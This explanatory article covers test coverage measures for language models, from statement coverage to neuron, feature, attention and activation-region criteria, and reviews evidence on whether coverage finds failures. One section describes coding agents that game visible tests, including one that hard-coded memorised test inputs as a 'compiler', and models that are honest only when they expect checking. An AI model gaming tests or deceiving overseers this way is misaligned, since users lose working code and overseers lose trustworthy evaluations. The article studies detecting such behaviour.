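# Internal Test Coverage for Language Models, and Whether It Can Reveal Unintended Behaviours

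## What is test coverage, and why look for it inside a language model?

Test coverage measures how much of a system a set of tests exercises. Programmers have measured it since the 1960s, mostly as code coverage, which is the share of the source code that executes when the tests run. Since 2017 researchers have tried to extend the idea to neural networks, and lately to large language models. A network's source code reveals almost nothing about its behaviour, so coverage has to be measured on the activity inside the network instead. Researchers want this measure because a model can pass an evaluation for the wrong reasons. If testers knew which parts of the model's internal machinery the evaluation had never exercised, they would have some idea where an unintended behaviour might have gone unnoticed.

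### Coverage of ordinary code

The simplest unit to count is the statement, a single instruction in a program. *Structural Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, works through a small function of 18 statements that decodes strings from the web. A plus sign becomes a space, a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits becomes the character with that code, and other characters stay as they are. A test suite is the set of inputs on which testers run the system. A suite of three ordinary strings executes 17 of the 18 statements, a statement coverage of 94%. The remaining statement, which reports a malformed digit, never runs.

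A fault in a statement can show up only when the statement runs, so that missed line means these tests have not checked what the function does with malformed digits. The tester can fix this by adding a string with a bad digit in it. Occasionally a line is missed for another reason, such as when the programmer handled a case that the specification left out, or when no possible input can reach the code.

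Branches are a finer unit than statements. A branch is one way out of a decision, such as the "true" or "false" exit of an if-statement. Suppose someone deletes the line of the decoder that copies ordinary characters. A test suite made of plus signs and percent codes still executes every remaining statement, so its statement coverage is 100% and the deletion goes undetected. But the suite never takes the exit for ordinary characters, which now leads to nothing, so it covers only 7 of the 8 branches, or 88%.

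Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, argue that most of the value of coverage is in showing which code the tests miss. Low coverage guarantees that large areas of a product are untested, but high coverage guarantees only that the tests executed the lines. They think that raising coverage the last few points towards 100% gives a false sense of security.

### Why full coverage is not proof

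An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a program has had enough testing. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) defines it in two ways. As a stopping rule, it takes a program, a specification and a test suite and returns true or false; as a measurement, it takes the same inputs and returns a number from 0 to 1. Choosing a pass mark turns the measurement into a stopping rule. A coverage criterion is an adequacy criterion that divides a system into units and defines when a test suite has exercised each one.

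In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart looked for stronger criteria, under which a successful test would imply that a program had no errors. As Zhu and colleagues recount, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion could meet the conditions this required, and they settled for practical approximations.

The decoder shows what goes wrong. To combine two hexadecimal digits, it should multiply the first by 16 and add the second. Let the programmer type 6 instead of 16. The single string "adequate+test%0Dexecution%7U" executes all 18 statements, including the faulty one. But the first digit in "%0D" is zero, and 6 × 0 + 13 equals 16 × 0 + 13. The program is wrong, the answer is right, and statement coverage stands at 100%. (*Structural Testing* elsewhere lists this string among those that would expose the slip; by the arithmetic, it would not.)

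Other faults do corrupt an internal value, but the corruption never reaches the output. Still others, which testers call missing-path faults, occur because necessary code was never written. If the specification requires the decoder to skip control characters and the programmer forgot to write that part, tests can execute every line without revealing the omission.

Coverage also doesn't measure whether the outputs were correct, so a suite that checks none of them can reach 100%. To measure whether tests would catch a mistake, Arguelles and colleagues recommend mutation testing, in which testers plant artificial faults in a program and count how many the suite detects.

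### Counting units in a neural network

A neural network runs the same code, mostly multiplication and addition, on nearly every input, and its behaviour comes from the learned numbers. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code in most of the systems tested but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. The paper proposed measuring test coverage by the share of neurons activated instead of the share of code executed.

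Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general formula that takes in this proposal and most of its successors:

coverage(f, D) = (1 / |U|) × Σ φ(f(u, D)), summed over every unit u in U

Here f is the network, D is the test suite and U is the set of units. The term f(u, D) gives the values of unit u on the suite, and φ turns those values into a score. When φ returns only 1 (covered) or 0 (not covered), the formula gives the share of units that are covered, as in statement coverage. A unit may be one neuron, a group of neurons in a layer, or a group spread over several layers.

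Neuron coverage is the simplest case. Each neuron is a unit, and it counts as covered if at least one test drives its output above a threshold t:

NCov(T) = |{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

T is the test suite and N the set of neurons. (The formula as printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x"; the definition in its prose requires only one.)

This rule ignores everything about a neuron except whether it once crossed a line. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, therefore proposed k-multisection neuron coverage. They record the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data, cut that range into k equal sections, and count the sections that the tests reach:

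KMNCov(T, k) = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

This example uses three neurons, two inputs, a threshold of 0.5 and k = 4. Every neuron ranges from 0 to 1 on the training data, so each section covers a quarter of that range.

| Neuron | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Above 0.5 at least once | Quarters reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes | 1 of 4 |
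| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | yes | 2 of 4 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | no | 1 of 4 |

Neuron coverage is 2/3, or 67%, and k-multisection coverage is 4/12, or 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0 raises neuron coverage to 100%, although neither the model nor the tests have changed, so a neuron coverage figure means little without its threshold. Input 1 adds nothing to neuron coverage once input 2 is in the suite, but it does cover another quarter of neuron B's range. Each input alone has a k-multisection coverage of exactly 3/12, since each neuron's value falls in one quarter of its range. *DeepGini* (2019) makes the general point that nearly all single tests have the same k-multisection coverage, which makes the measure useless for ranking tests one by one.

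Neither measure records combinations. Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with an imagined classifier that mistakes a clown for a car because its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active. A test suite with an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without activating them on the same input. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists some later criteria that do count combinations, clusters or paths through several layers. Researchers still disagree about whether increasing coverage by any of these measures helps to find faults.

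### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a hidden state for every token, which is a vector of d numbers that carries what the model has computed about that token so far.

A layer updates the hidden states in two steps. In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel. Each head uses the hidden states to compute three vectors per token, a query q, a key k and a value v, and combines them as softmax(qkᵀ / √d_k) v, where d_k is the number of entries in each key. For each token, the head compares the token's query with the keys, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In models that write text from left to right, this average includes only the token itself and earlier tokens.

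In the feed-forward step, the layer passes each hidden state separately through a wide row of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers and applies a nonlinear function to it, and the layer adds the neurons' combined output back to the hidden state. A tester can record the attention weights, the neuron outputs, or the region in which a hidden state falls. All of these are computed anew at every token, so a prompt of 500 tokens gives each feed-forward neuron 500 chances to cross a threshold.

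The individual numbers in a hidden state make poor units for measuring coverage. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word "neuron" only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, as the feed-forward step does when it applies a nonlinear function to each one. The architecture does not single out the coordinates of the hidden state in this way. In principle, one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, which would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same but change a coverage count over those coordinates.

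### Why one neuron often responds to unrelated things

Feed-forward neurons have a different problem, because many respond to several unrelated things (they are "polysemantic"). *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages) and Korean text. One Korean sentence would cover this neuron, so the coverage figure would not show a tester that the suite had no HTTP requests.

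The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks that had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each property was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

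This arrangement causes interference between properties. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a property at full strength also looks like each of its neighbours at about a third of full strength. This does little harm when few properties occur together. But a neuron aligned with one corner of the pentagon also responds to the two neighbouring corners, and so to three of the five properties. Larger spaces have room for far more properties, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

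Elhage and colleagues are cautious about generalising from toy networks to real ones, and they note that polysemantic neurons would appear even without superposition if the properties simply failed to line up with the neurons. Either way, a tester who knows that a neuron is covered still cannot tell which of its several triggers the suite has tried. This problem may be worst where it matters most, in mechanisms (the internal computations that produce behaviours) that ordinary inputs seldom set off. Such mechanisms may well depend on rare properties, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes as natural candidates for superposition.

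### How a sparse autoencoder splits up a hidden state

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover the overlapping directions. In the basic version that Shu and colleagues describe, it takes a hidden state z of d numbers and works in two steps:

h(z) = ReLU(z W_enc + b_enc)

ẑ = h(z) W_dec + b_dec

The encoder produces a list h(z) of m numbers, with m much larger than d, and the ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list. W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Training minimises

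‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h(z)‖₁

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises large totals in h(z), which pushes most entries to zero. A larger α gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

Each of the m entries is a feature, and the matching row of W_dec is its direction. The autoencoder describes a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released such dictionaries for every layer of seven models. For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the dictionary has about 65,000 features. The encoder keeps only the 50 or 100 largest entries, so at most about one feature in 650 is active at a time. To label a feature, researchers commonly collect the passages on which it is most active and have another language model summarise what those passages have in common.

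Feature coverage is the share of a chosen set of features, rather than neurons, that a test suite activates. A missed feature, unlike a missed neuron, comes with a short description that gives a tester a starting point for writing the missing test. The description can be wrong, and the feature dictionary can leave out some of the model's mechanisms.

### Two coding assistants with the same score

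A rival behaviour is an unintended behaviour that fits the results seen so far as well as the intended one does. For example, suppose one coding assistant solves the tasks its users set, while another does whatever makes the visible tests pass. The second assistant usually solves the task too, but occasionally it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Both get the same score on an ordinary test suite, which is scored by whether the visible tests pass.

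Real agents do something like this. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a visible test suite that tests capabilities one at a time and a hidden suite that combines them. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden suites. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. The visible tests might well execute nearly all of such a program. Code coverage can't show that the real compiler is a missing path, because it only flags lines that exist.

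Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent optimises the score at the expense of the user's goal. This seems too quick, because weaker models had larger gaps, and some of the failures may come from a limited ability to make the parts of a big program work together. Individual cases can also be ambiguous. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that identified which settings the visible tests used for a date calculation and added a branch to suit them. This might be overfitting or a fair reading of what the maintainers wanted.

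Hidden tests help, but a rival behaviour can fit them too. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, several heuristic solutions passed the held-out tests, though on clearly specified problems no outright hack passed them all. Deception is even harder to detect, because an honest model and a model that is honest only when it expects to be checked will give the same answers on every test that looks like a test. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected in the "interpretability gap" between what models do and what anyone understands of how they do it.

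Internal coverage might help here because the two assistants should differ somewhere in their computation, even though their scores are alike. Suppose a dictionary holds features for recognising test files, for hard-coding an expected answer, or for considering whether anyone will read the code, and a suite of 1,000 tasks activates none of them. The perfect score is then little evidence of what the assistant does when those features are active, just as the three ordinary strings didn't test malformed digits. The tester would know which tasks to write next. Ruling out the rival behaviour would be more ambitious, even if a suite activated all such features and the assistant still behaved well. Full code coverage couldn't rule out faults even in a decoder of 18 statements, where the list of statements was complete and anyone could read what each one did.

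## How are attention, neurons and activation regions turned into coverage measures?

A program comes with a list of statements to cover, but a transformer does not, so testers have to define what to cover before they can measure coverage. They must choose which numbers inside the model to treat as neurons, how to combine a neuron's values across tokens, and how to handle answers generated one token at a time. Researchers have made these choices differently, so the same test suite can get very different coverage figures.

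### Which numbers count as neurons

Ren and colleagues record four sets of numbers in every layer. In the attention step, they record the concatenated outputs of all the heads, before and after multiplication by an output matrix. In the feed-forward step, they record the neurons' values after the nonlinear function and the layer's final output. They leave out the queries, keys and values, which they regard as intermediate quantities in computing attention rather than as separate units.

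This is debatable, because only one of the four sets, the feed-forward neurons after the nonlinear function, meets the stricter standard of Elhage and colleagues. Leaving out queries and keys also loses information about which tokens a head draws on, which might differ between two prompts even when the head's outputs are similar. Ren and colleagues themselves suggest that future criteria should include queries, keys and values, which may help to distinguish inputs that cause errors from harmless noise.

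### One value per prompt or one per token

Ren and colleagues average each neuron's outputs over all tokens in a prompt to get a single value. They took the idea from image networks, where testers commonly pool a filter's output over all positions in the image. They argue that averaging reduces noise, reduces the computation needed to measure coverage, and works for any transformer.

But averaging hides short bursts. If a neuron's output is 10 at one token of a 500-token prompt and zero everywhere else, its average is 0.02. Negative outputs can also cancel positive ones. The table compares three rules on an invented five-token prompt, with a threshold of 0.5.

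| Neuron | Outputs at the five tokens | Average above 0.5 | Above 0.5 at any token | Above 0.5 at more than two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0.9, 0 | no (0.18) | yes | no |
| E | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.7 | yes (0.54) | yes | yes |
| F | 0.9, −0.8, 0.9, −0.7, 0.9 | no (0.24) | yes | yes |

Neuron D matters most to someone looking for a rival behaviour. A mechanism that detects test files might be active only at the last token of the file name, which would barely change an average over all tokens.

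Counting a neuron as covered if it crosses the threshold at any token has the opposite problem. If a neuron crosses the threshold on a random 1% of tokens, a single 500-token prompt has a 99.3% chance of covering it, so a few long prompts could cover nearly every neuron. A suite of long documents will also look more thorough than a suite of short questions, whatever the documents are about.

### Attention weights as units: Mask Neuron Coverage

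In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) avoided pooling by treating each token position as a separate set of units. Their criterion is the only one for transformers listed in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, which reviews 89 papers up to April 2025.

The criterion has two kinds of unit. A word-level neuron is one coordinate of the hidden state at one position and one layer. An attention-level neuron is one attention weight, which is how much position i draws on position j in a given head. As in k-multisection coverage, the tester cuts each neuron's range into bins. Before any masking, the formula is

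coverage = (word bins reached + λ × attention bins reached) / (all word bins + λ × all attention bins)

where λ sets how heavily attention counts.

The number of units is large even for BERT, a small model from 2018. Texts of up to 128 tokens give 128 × 768 × 13, or about 1.28 million, word-level neurons and 128 × 128 × 12 × 12, or about 2.4 million, attention weights. The paper gives the neuron count as "0.1 million", which is the count for a single layer. With ten bins for each neuron and attention weight, there would be about 36 million bins to cover. Each unit belongs to a specific token position, so the same sentence reaches different units if it starts one token later, and a suite of short sentences can never reach the units at position 100.

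To cut this down, Sekhon and colleagues learn two masks, one marking which words in the vocabulary matter for the task and one marking which pairs of words matter. They add a layer after the word embeddings, freeze the rest of the model, and train the new layer to switch off as much as it can without changing the model's predictions. Bins for unimportant words or pairs then no longer count as reached, but the printed formula keeps them in the denominator, so a test suite's masked coverage can't reach 100%.

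The masks are a sensible way to save effort when testing a sentiment classifier. They would be risky in a search for rival behaviours, because they depend on which words affected predictions in the data used to train them. A rare phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour might never have affected a prediction in that data, so the mask could remove the units the tester needs to see.

In the main experiment, Sekhon and colleagues generated up to 1,500 tests for each of 23 kinds of change to a sentence, such as adding typos, swapping names or negating a claim. They went through the tests in order, dropped any that did not raise coverage by at least a set amount, and compared failure rates before and after this filtering. According to the paper's summary, the filtered suites are 64% smaller on average and detect failures 13% better.

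The second figure, a gain of 13.8 percentage points in BERT's failure rate, is much weaker than it looks because it uses the best of ten filtering thresholds for each kind of change. Averaged over all ten thresholds, the gain is only 1.6 points for BERT, and the failure rate falls by 1.9 points for RoBERTa, a similar model. Several of the best results are failure rates of exactly 100%, probably because a strict threshold leaves very few tests. In a related experiment with RoBERTa, the strictest threshold removed about 97% of the tests. A much smaller suite can also find fewer failures in total, even if its failure rate is higher.

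The masks made little difference, since the unmasked version gained 13.5 points for BERT under the same best-threshold rule. Sekhon and colleagues also used coverage to choose extra training examples. On sentiment classification, accuracy was 90.41% with these examples and 90.45% with examples chosen at random.

### Coverage over the steps of an answer: LeCov

BERT classifies a text in one pass, but a chatbot runs once for every token it writes. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) proposed nine coverage criteria that take these steps into account. Its experiments used Vicuna and two sizes of LLaMA2, which are open models and small by today's standards.

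Four of the criteria concern attention. Unlike Mask Neuron Coverage, they use the vector that a head outputs instead of its attention weights. At each step the tester reduces this vector to one number, its mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy the extremes are). The range of that number is then cut into k sections for each head:

coverage = (sections reached, added up over all heads) / (k × number of heads)

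This keeps the count small but discards most of what the head computed. All four statistics stay the same when the vector's entries are reordered, so (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3) fall in the same section under all four criteria, even though they may carry quite different information to the next layer.

Three criteria concern feed-forward neurons. "Instant hyperactive" coverage counts a neuron if its output exceeds a threshold h at any step of any answer:

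IHNC = |{n : out(n, x, t) > h for some test x and step t}| / |N|

"Frequent hyperactive" coverage requires more than r such steps within one answer, as in the last column of the table above. "Instant top-k" coverage counts a neuron if it was ever among the k most active in its layer. The last two criteria concern uncertainty, and divide the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, or the average likelihood of its output, into k sections. Both are properties of the output, so they don't show which parts of the model produced it.

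To find out whether the criteria respond to variety, Xie and colleagues built suites from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each suite had 1,000 tests, generated by altering 100 starting questions. The starting questions came from one, two, three or all of the dataset's categories. These are some of the results for LLaMA2-7B:

| Criterion | One category | Three categories | All categories |
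|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of head output | 8.0% | 8.4% | 9.4% |
| Skewness of head output | 9.2% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| Instant hyperactive neurons | 90.8% | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| Instant top-k neurons | 18.8% | 21.7% | 32.1% |
| Frequent hyperactive neurons | 70.1% | 75.3% | 77.6% |
| Entropy | 72.8% | 78.3% | 85.3% |

Coverage almost always rises with the number of categories, and since all the suites are the same size, the rise is not simply due to more tests. The only fall is in LLaMA2-13B, where coverage of the variance of head outputs drops from 7.5% to 7.1% when a second category is added. In Vicuna, instant hyperactive coverage stays at 93.3% when a third is added. Coverage therefore reflects the range of topics in a suite, but a tester could also see that range from the category labels. One category of questions was enough to cover 91% of neurons under the "any step" rule, which shows how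 easily a criterion can saturate.

Next, Xie and colleagues ranked tests by coverage to see whether the top 5%, 10% or 15% were the most likely to expose a failure. They scored each ranking by its mean absolute error, where lower is better. On factual questions from the NQ-Open dataset, frequent hyperactive coverage scored 0.48 for Vicuna, against about 0.56 for a random order. The two uncertainty criteria did worse than random, at about 0.67. No criterion was best in every case. Likelihood coverage had the lowest error for LLaMA2-7B on TruthfulQA (0.41), but its error on TriviaQA, another question set, was 0.71, again worse than random.

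They also used coverage to guide the search for new failures. Their program repeatedly alters a prompt, runs the model, and keeps the altered prompt for further changes if it raises coverage. On average across four datasets, 76% of its tests triggered a failure in LLaMA2-7B and 49% in Vicuna, against 57% and 43% for the comparison methods. One of those methods is a fair control because it made the same alterations but chose at random which prompts to keep.

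It is less clear that all these failures came from defects in the model. The alterations included deleting random words and swapping two words. Ren and colleagues excluded word swaps from their own experiments because a swap can change the meaning, as when "I saw a man with a telescope" becomes "I saw a telescope with a man". If an alteration changes a question's meaning, an answer marked wrong is weak evidence of a defect.

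### Linear regions, and why a transformer has none

Most of the criteria so far look at one number at a time. An activation region, a part of activation space treated as one unit, captures many numbers at once. For networks built from ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero, there is an exact way to define such regions. Take a tiny network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1)

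When x is below 0, both neurons are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is x. Above 1, both are on and the output is 2 − x. So the network's graph has three straight pieces, one for each on/off pattern that can occur. Larger ReLU networks also compute a fixed linear formula, Ax + b, as long as the pattern of active neurons stays the same.

Coverage of these regions would be more useful than statement coverage, because with enough tests in a region, a tester could work out the network's output on every other input there. Two tests are enough for each piece of the tiny network, where the output is a line, and d + 1 well-chosen tests are enough for a region of a network with d inputs. But there may be too many regions to test, because m neurons have up to 2^m on/off patterns. Some patterns are impossible (in the example, the second neuron can't be on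 while the first is off), but finding out which ones is also hard in a large network.

Transformers don't have such regions at all. Suppose a head draws on two tokens. The first has an attention score of s and a value of s, and the second has a score and a value of 0. After the softmax, the output is

s × eˢ / (eˢ + 1) = s / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

This curve is not a straight line on any interval. It is the SiLU function, which many language models use in their feed-forward layers instead of ReLU. In these models, neither the attention step nor the feed-forward step is exactly linear within an activation region. A tester can still record which neurons are positive and which are negative, but two inputs with the same pattern no longer go through the same linear formula, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

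### Substitutes for exact regions

Without exact regions, researchers have to define the boundaries themselves. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes how TensorFuzz, a testing tool from 2019, does this by distance. The tool compares a layer's activations on each new input with those it has already seen, and if the nearest are further away than a set threshold, the input starts a new cluster. Coverage is the number of clusters. There is no total to divide by, so a tester can see that a suite is still reaching new clusters but not how much remains uncovered.

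Surprise adequacy, from the same year, measures how far the activations on a test are from those on the training data. The tester divides the range of possible surprise into equal buckets, and coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test. A good suite should include inputs ranging from familiar to very strange. But the measure reduces all of activation space to a single scale, so a poem in an unusual dialect and a request to tamper with a log file could be equally surprising, and the second one tested would not increase coverage. A language model's training data is also often secret and too large to compare against in full, so testers would have to use a sample.

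A third approach turns the model into a map of states with arrows between them. It began with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and update a single state vector as they go. *DeepCruiser* (2018), a method for testing speech recognition systems, records these vectors on the training data and keeps the k directions in which they vary most (a technique called principal component analysis, or PCA). It cuts each direction into m intervals, which gives a grid of mᵏ cells, and each cell is one abstract state. State coverage is then

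BSCov = |states visited by both tests and training data| / |states visited by training data|

If the training data visited four cells and the tests visit two of them plus a fifth, state coverage is 50%. The fifth cell counts towards boundary coverage, a separate measure for states just outside those visited in training. Transition coverage is the share of moves between cells seen in training that also occur in the tests. A test suite that covers every transition also covers every state.

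DeepStellar, a 2019 successor by the same researchers, kept this grid and treated the map as a Markov chain, with a probability for each transition. *DeepCover* (2024) uses far fewer states, reducing a 64-dimensional recurrent network to between 25 and 100.

Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, applied the method to language models. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, they joined the outputs of all 32 layers, giving 131,072 numbers per token. They reduced these with PCA, divided the result into states with a grid or a clustering algorithm, and fitted a Markov model to the sequence of states. They then gave each state a score, such as the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through it. A low score is a warning sign, which a neuron count alone can't provide. In their experiments, they detected adversarial attacks with an area under the ROC curve of up to 83%, depending on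 the settings, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect.

Song and colleagues use coverage to judge the map. They count the states in the test data that were missing from it, and treat a low count as a sign that the map is complete. A tester would instead use the same count to judge the test suite, and might welcome a test that reaches a state missing from the map.

PCA is also a poor fit for rare mechanisms, because it keeps the directions with the most variance. A property that shifts the hidden state by 10 units along its own direction, but only on one token in 10,000, adds a variance of about 0.01. A property that shifts the state by 1 unit on half of all tokens adds 0.25. PCA would drop the first direction before the second, although the rare property is ten times as strong when it appears. A later criterion avoids this by clustering only along directions chosen for their link to safety.

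### Experts as ready-made units

In mixture-of-experts models, another possible unit is the expert. Each expert is one of many separate feed-forward networks in a layer, and a small router sends each token to the few experts with the highest scores. This choice is discrete, like a branch in a program, so a tester can record it without choosing a threshold. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) already collects the data needed for this measure, but uses it to compare how models process Hebrew and English. For each expert in each layer, it records the share of tokens routed to that expert. An expert with a share above zero would count as covered.

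Such a criterion would probably saturate quickly, because training usually includes a load-balancing term that spreads tokens across the experts, and the Hebrew study had several million routing decisions per language. Covering an expert would also prove little, since one expert, like a polysemantic neuron, may respond to several unrelated patterns. *RouterInterp* (2026), which describes in words what makes a router choose a given expert, allows for experts that need a separate description for each pattern.

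Counting combinations of experts would give a finer measure, but a layer that picks 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible selections. The route a model takes is also not always a good one. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that training scores only the route the model took, not the alternatives. They changed two models' success rates on competition mathematics by adjusting only the router in the final layer. A token may therefore reach an expert that counts as covered while a more suitable one goes unused.

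### What the counting costs

Ren and colleagues worked out formulas for how the time and memory needed by ten coverage criteria grow with the size of the model and the test suite. The basic criteria need little of either. Neuron coverage, for example, needs one yes-or-no entry per neuron, and its running time is proportional to the number of tests times the number of neurons. Time and memory rise steeply for criteria that count combinations of neurons. The table applies these formulas to a layer of 4,096 neurons.

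| What the criterion tracks | Entries |
|---|---|
| Each neuron, on or off | 4,096 |
| Each neuron, 100 sections | 409,600 |
| Covariance of every pair | 8.4 million |
| Every on/off pattern of every pair | 34 million |
| Every on/off pattern of every triple | 92 billion |
| Every on/off pattern along paths through three such layers | 550 billion |

Ren and colleagues class the criteria in the last three rows as exponential and leave them out of their experiments. The computation grows exponentially with the size of the combination or the length of the path, so checking only pairs might still be manageable. Ren and colleagues also leave out a criterion that looks for pairs of tests differing in a single neuron of a layer. Its computation grows with the square of both the number of tests and the number of neurons, rather than exponentially.

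Mask Neuron Coverage has a separate problem with long texts because it needs a unit for every pair of positions. Each head has about 16,000 attention weights at 128 tokens but 10 billion at 100,000 tokens, a length that current models handle routinely.

Of the criteria that Ren and colleagues kept, the covariance measure needs the least computation to account for how neurons within a layer vary together. Adding a test can lower it, which is odd for a coverage measure. Covariance measures spread, and a new value within about one standard deviation of the mean reduces that spread. Ren and colleagues also kept a causality-aware criterion, which they ran on only three layers to limit computation.

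Simple coverage criteria seem feasible for large language models, although *RACC* (2026), which proposes a criterion for safety testing, calls most neural-network criteria computationally prohibitive at that scale. When Ren and colleagues used neuron coverage to guide the generation of 10,000 inputs, it took about 97 seconds on classification tasks and 36 minutes on tasks where the model writes text. Three simple criteria together took a little over two hours on the writing tasks. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they expect the overhead to become a burden for much larger ones. They suggest measuring only selected tokens or layers, but the number of possible selections grows exponentially, and a tester who records only some layers will miss any mechanism that operates in the others.

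## Do tests that raise internal coverage find more failures?

Researchers have debated this question since 2017, first for image classifiers and more recently for language models. More varied test suites usually have higher coverage, but there is little evidence that raising coverage makes a suite much better at revealing failures.

### The dispute over image classifiers

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage as part of a program that alters images until similar networks disagree about them. The program found thousands of errors. The researchers also showed that different kinds of image activate different neurons. In a small digit classifier, each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 of these, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. They concluded that neuron coverage reflects how many of a network's learned rules the tests have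 exercised.

But their program found fewer errors when it was set to raise coverage. From 2,000 starting images, it found 871 disagreements without the coverage goal and 776 when coverage was added as a goal, and two repeats also found fewer with it. Pei and colleagues reply that the smaller set was more varied, and that near-copies of a single mistake can easily inflate the count. This is reasonable, since a tester would rather have 50 different bugs than 100 copies of one. However, they measured variety by how much the pixels had changed from the original image, which doesn't show that the errors had different causes.

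Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that earlier studies had found many faults because their search methods were aimed at finding them, and that the high coverage probably had little to do with it. In preliminary experiments, they found that adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong) were almost everywhere in the finely divided space that coverage criteria define, while natural inputs were sparse.

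Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported the largest of these studies in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified two standard methods for generating adversarial examples by adding a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly over the neurons, which raises coverage. They generated 2,095 suites of 100 images and correlated coverage with the share of images that fooled the network. Of 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only 2 were strong and positive, both from the same small network under the same attack.

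Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images and more lopsided predictions. In one case, a balanced set of handwritten digits was altered until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8, the digit that had activated the most neurons before the changes.

This experiment is somewhat biased against coverage, because the attack is optimised for two goals at once. The average success rate fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the largest weight, but many other second goals might have caused a similar drop. The result therefore shows that raising coverage and finding failures are different goals, but not that high coverage makes a test suite worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against pursuing neuron coverage for its own sake, but they don't call it useless.

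Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that coverage, variety and the power to reveal faults are three separate things. This challenges the defence that coverage is useful because it measures the variety of a test suite. A suite of many different rare cases is varied but may have low coverage, because it leaves out most ordinary cases. A single test that reveals a fault usually covers less than a large suite of ordinary tests that reveals none. Researchers therefore have to compare coverage with variety and with failures separately.

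### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues made both comparisons for transformers ranging from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA, with 7 billion. Four of their six tasks were classification tasks: sorting news, judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation.

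They tested seven criteria: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, the covariance measure, a variant of that measure that skips any test that would lower the score, the causality-aware criterion, boundary coverage and strong activation coverage. Boundary coverage counts neurons pushed above or below their range on the training data, and strong activation coverage counts only those pushed above it. They used three thresholds for neuron coverage and three values of k, which makes 11 settings.

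A rise in coverage after adversarial examples are added to a suite may not show that coverage responds to errors, because the same number of harmless new texts might raise it just as much. Several earlier studies took such a rise as a sign that it does. The criteria do well by that standard. For Llama-2 on the classification tasks, boundary coverage is 0.450 on 5,000 ordinary texts and rises to as much as 0.675 when 5,000 adversarial texts are added.

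Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and made two altered sets of the same size. For the noise set, they changed characters or words without changing the model's answer. For the adversarial set, attack programs made similar changes until the model got the answer wrong. In one pair of questions, changing "How" to "Htow" didn't affect the answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model wrongly treat the questions as equivalent.

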